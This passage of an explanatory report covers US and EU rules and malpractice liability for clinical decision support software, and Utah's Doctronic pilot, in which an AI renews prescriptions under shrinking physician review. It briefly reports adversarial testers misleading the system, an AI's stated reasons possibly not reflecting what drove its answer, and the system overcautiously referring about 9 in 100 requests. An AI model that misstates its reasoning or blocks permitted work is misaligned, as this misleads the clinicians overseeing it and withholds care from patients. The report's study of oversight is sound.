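2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as guidelines.
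3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables those professionals to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide.

A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor counts as a pattern and fails the first criterion. Drug interaction warnings, order sets and reminders can be exempt from regulation. Software that advises patients does not qualify, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

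The fourth criterion concerns what the software is designed to allow, so it would still qualify if a doctor approved every recommendation without reading it. The FDA recommends that companies describe the intended patients, the data, the method and the test results, and that the output identify missing information. For example, a note that no recent INR is on file could help the doctor of the 74-year-old woman with the urinary infection. But a company can meet most of these recommendations with a document that few doctors open. The FDA says only that developers may need usability tests "in some cases", and it does not ask how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch.

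### One answer or a list

In its previous guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA held that software naming one specific treatment failed the third criterion, because users are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. Software offering a ranked list of treatments could pass.

In January 2026 the FDA kept this reading of the law but relaxed its enforcement. It does not intend to apply device requirements to software that gives one recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Such software legally remains a device, so the FDA could reverse the policy without a new law.

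| Software for clinicians | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments | Exempt if it meets the other criteria | Same |
| One specific treatment | Regulated as a device | No enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| Advice for urgent decisions | Fails the third criterion | Fails the fourth criterion |

The law firm Covington explains the case for the change: developers had apparently needed to list several options even when good practice allowed only one treatment. If a culture shows that only one antibiotic will work for the woman, listing two more would give her doctor no real choice, and a hurried doctor might pick one that won't work.

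The FDA itself made the case against this in 2022. A doctor who sees only one antibiotic on the screen may stop looking for alternatives. There is little evidence for this particular danger. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute. The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues also does not suggest that a ranked list protects patients.

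More seriously, the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The developer has to judge in advance whether only one option will be appropriate, although that depends on the patient. Doctors could reasonably disagree about which antibiotic to give the woman and whether to admit her to hospital, so a program that gave her doctor one plan might fall outside the policy. Yet one of the FDA's examples of acceptable software recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, which is close to what her doctor would want.

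The guidance also does not address AI, according to Covington, and does not specify how the FDA will treat chatbots for clinicians. A language model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer, so it is hard to say what reviewing the "basis" of its advice would mean.

The FDA published the new guidance without first inviting public comment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) notes that opponents might challenge it in court on that ground.

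### When there is no time to check

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may therefore avoid regulation, but software that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours or warns of sepsis is regulated as a device.

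If the woman is stable, software that lists suitable antibiotics, shows the kidney result it used and links to the guidelines would probably meet all four criteria. If she becomes confused and her blood pressure falls, software that warns of sepsis would be a device. Many patients are between these two states, and Covington points out that the FDA has not said when a decision becomes time-critical.

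The FDA's examples of exempt software assume that the clinician has enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice. Even in an ordinary ten-minute appointment, a family doctor who has the training rarely has enough time.

### The European rules

European law has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating individual patients. A program that only stores records or searches the literature is generally not a device. In *Snitem*, a 2017 case decided under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that software can be a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The software that gave the warning about the woman's warfarin could thus be regulated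 as a device in France but exempt in the United States.

Software that informs treatment decisions is in at least class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An outside body must assess any product in class IIa or above before it goes on sale.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI in such products as high-risk and adds duties for it. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of what the article calls automation bias. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

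This goes further than the American criterion because it also covers the person doing the checking. A hospital that penalised doctors for rejecting proposals would not really be giving them the authority to oversee the system. But awareness of automation bias may be a weak safeguard, since even the specially trained physicians in the Pakistani trial scored much lower when the advice was flawed.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The later date covers medical devices that need an outside assessment, including most software that proposes treatment. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these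 duties would no longer apply directly. Until 2028, the device rules provide most of the protection.

### Malpractice when a doctor follows or rejects advice

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done, and following a software recommendation is not in itself a defence.

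Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked through the consequences in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, varying whether the software recommends standard care, whether the recommendation is correct, and whether the doctor follows it. The table shows the cases in which the patient is harmed.

| Software recommends | Doctor's response | Likely result for the doctor |
|---|---|---|
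| Standard care | Follows it | Not liable |
| Standard care | Rejects it | Liable |
| Unusual care | Follows it | Liable |
| Unusual care | Rejects it and gives standard care | Not liable |

A doctor's liability depends on whether the care was standard, even when the software was right. If a program correctly predicts that an unusual antibiotic would suit a patient best, but the doctor prescribes the usual drug and the patient does badly, the doctor is probably not liable. If the doctor follows an unusual recommendation that turns out to be wrong, the patient has a strong claim. Price and colleagues concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they already planned, which limits its benefit where it could improve on current practice. They added that the standard may change if most doctors come to consult such software, and failing to consult it could then become negligent.

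Juries may not reason this way. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of the four scenarios in the table. When the software had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way. Participants seem to have given doctors some credit for following the software as well as for giving standard care.

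A later experiment suggests that ignoring a correct AI warning carries especially high legal risk. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had flagged it. When the AI had flagged the bleed but participants also learned how often its warnings were false, 49% sided with the patient.

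These participants read short scenarios and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. But the results suggest that a recorded warning could become evidence against the doctor who overrode it. Even if a doctor had good reason to override hundreds of false warnings, a lawyer could show the jury only the one that proved correct. A doctor who fears this may accept doubtful advice to avoid leaving a record of rejecting it.

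Court cases offer little guidance so far. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found 51 American court decisions on physical injuries involving software, most of it older and simpler than today's language models.

### Whether the software's maker pays

American patients can also sue the software's maker, but this is difficult. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and makers of drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor. Patients may also struggle to prove that a complex model was defective and that another design would have been safer.

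The EU's new product liability directive makes it easier for injured patients to bring claims against software makers. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

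Suppose a program has the woman's full drug list but proposes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole without mentioning her warfarin. Her doctor approves it and she bleeds. She could claim against the maker, and the maker could not reduce its payment to her by arguing that the doctor should have noticed the interaction. If nobody had entered the warfarin, she would find it much harder to show that the software was defective.

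### Who should answer for an error

Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers.

Some doctors who approve software's proposals are in this position. A company can sell the software on the basis that a clinician will check each proposal, and a hospital can then give the clinician a minute to do it. If a proposal is wrong because a fact was missing or because the model learned a pattern from biased records, the doctor may have had no realistic way to find the error. Blaming the doctor would then do little to prevent the next one, because only the company can correct the model and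 only the hospital can allow more time for checking.

The reply is that someone has to answer to the patient. She chose to trust her doctor but did not choose the software, its maker or the hospital's settings. If the doctor could blame the software and its maker could blame the doctor for approving the proposal, she might get neither an explanation nor compensation. Personal responsibility also gives the doctor a reason to read the proposal.

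These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The patient's doctor can owe her an explanation and reasonable care, while the software maker and the hospital pay for faults that only they could have prevented. The doctor's share of the liability should then depend on whether a competent doctor could have found the error with the information and time available. The legal standard of care allows this, but a jury that knows the outcome may overestimate how easy the error was to see.

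### Prescription renewals in Utah

In a Utah pilot, the state is removing the doctor's approval of prescription renewals step by step. Doctronic, a health technology company, offers a system that renews existing prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. In October 2025, the state agreed to set aside some of its licensing rules for a year, under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

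Suppose the 74-year-old woman lives in Utah and her blood pressure tablets are running out:

1. She proves her identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the old label or bottle.
2. The system matches the name and drug, then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about her health and checks for drug interactions.
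4. It recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes her to a physician if, for example, she needs a new blood test.

The system cannot start a drug or change a dose, so it could not prescribe the antibiotic for her infection. The original list of about 190 drugs excluded controlled substances and injections. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a physician at the company.

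Physician review shrinks in three phases. In the first, a physician reviews every prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and the company checks 10% of the system's decisions. In the third, review relies on random samples. In the AMA's classification, this moves the software from Level I towards Level III, where it acts unless someone intervenes.

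Doctronic argues that doctors often renew such prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of their area. If the alternative is a quick signature or a missed month of tablets, automated questions could be an improvement. The state's Medical Licensing Board replied that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to reassess the dose, side effects and new interactions. In April 2026 the board, which had learned of the pilot only after its launch, asked the state to suspend it. The state responded that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). Physician review addresses the concern about current patients, but the concern about later phases remains.

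### What the first five months showed

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report the pilot's first results, which are roughly as follows per 100 requests.

| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 66 |
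| First physician wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate on the information available | 2 |
| System passed the request to a physician, who agreed that this was necessary | 19 |
| System passed the request to a physician, who thought it overcautious | 9 |

The physicians therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or 97% after the second review. The higher figure is biased in the system's favor, because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had hesitated. A second review of the approved renewals might have raised doubts about some of those too. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on the information its system had collected, so they could easily have overlooked something relevant that it had not collected. The sample was small, and the agreement rate does not measure whether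 patients stayed healthier. The state has since begun an independent review.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to mislead the system, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

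The state later tightened the pilot. It removed butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug on average. Each group of drugs now requires 250 prescriptions and the office's approval.

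Even a review of 250 renewals can miss rare harms. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, based on the usual approximation for the upper 95% confidence limit, three divided by the number of cases. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors, and physicians who checked 10% of the renewals would review only about 12 of them.

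### Responsibility without approval

Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even in the phases when no physician reviews it beforehand. The office says the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who acts only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. This protects the physician from state discipline for that role, but not from a lawsuit.

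Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself. This is better for a harmed patient than a dispute over who should have noticed the mistake. But TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients. She also warns that once such a system is accepted, its maker may change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

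Federal law is also unsettled. The Cures Act exemption is of little use to Doctronic in the later phases, because no professional reviews the recommendation before the software acts on it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

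Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician checking every renewal. Its results therefore don't yet cover renewals that no physician checks. The initial term ran until October 2026, and any continuation needed a new decision by the office.

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the state is bringing in outside evaluators. One of the companies, Nolla Health, uses AI to write first prescriptions for acne, limited to eight creams and similar skin treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients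 before they go out and for the next 400 within about a week afterwards. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. The licensing board, which this time met the company before approval, chooses the physician who oversees the reviews.

A late check may be acceptable for an acne cream, since the wrong one will usually cause no more than redness or peeling. But a mistake with a drug such as warfarin could cause bleeding long before a monthly review.
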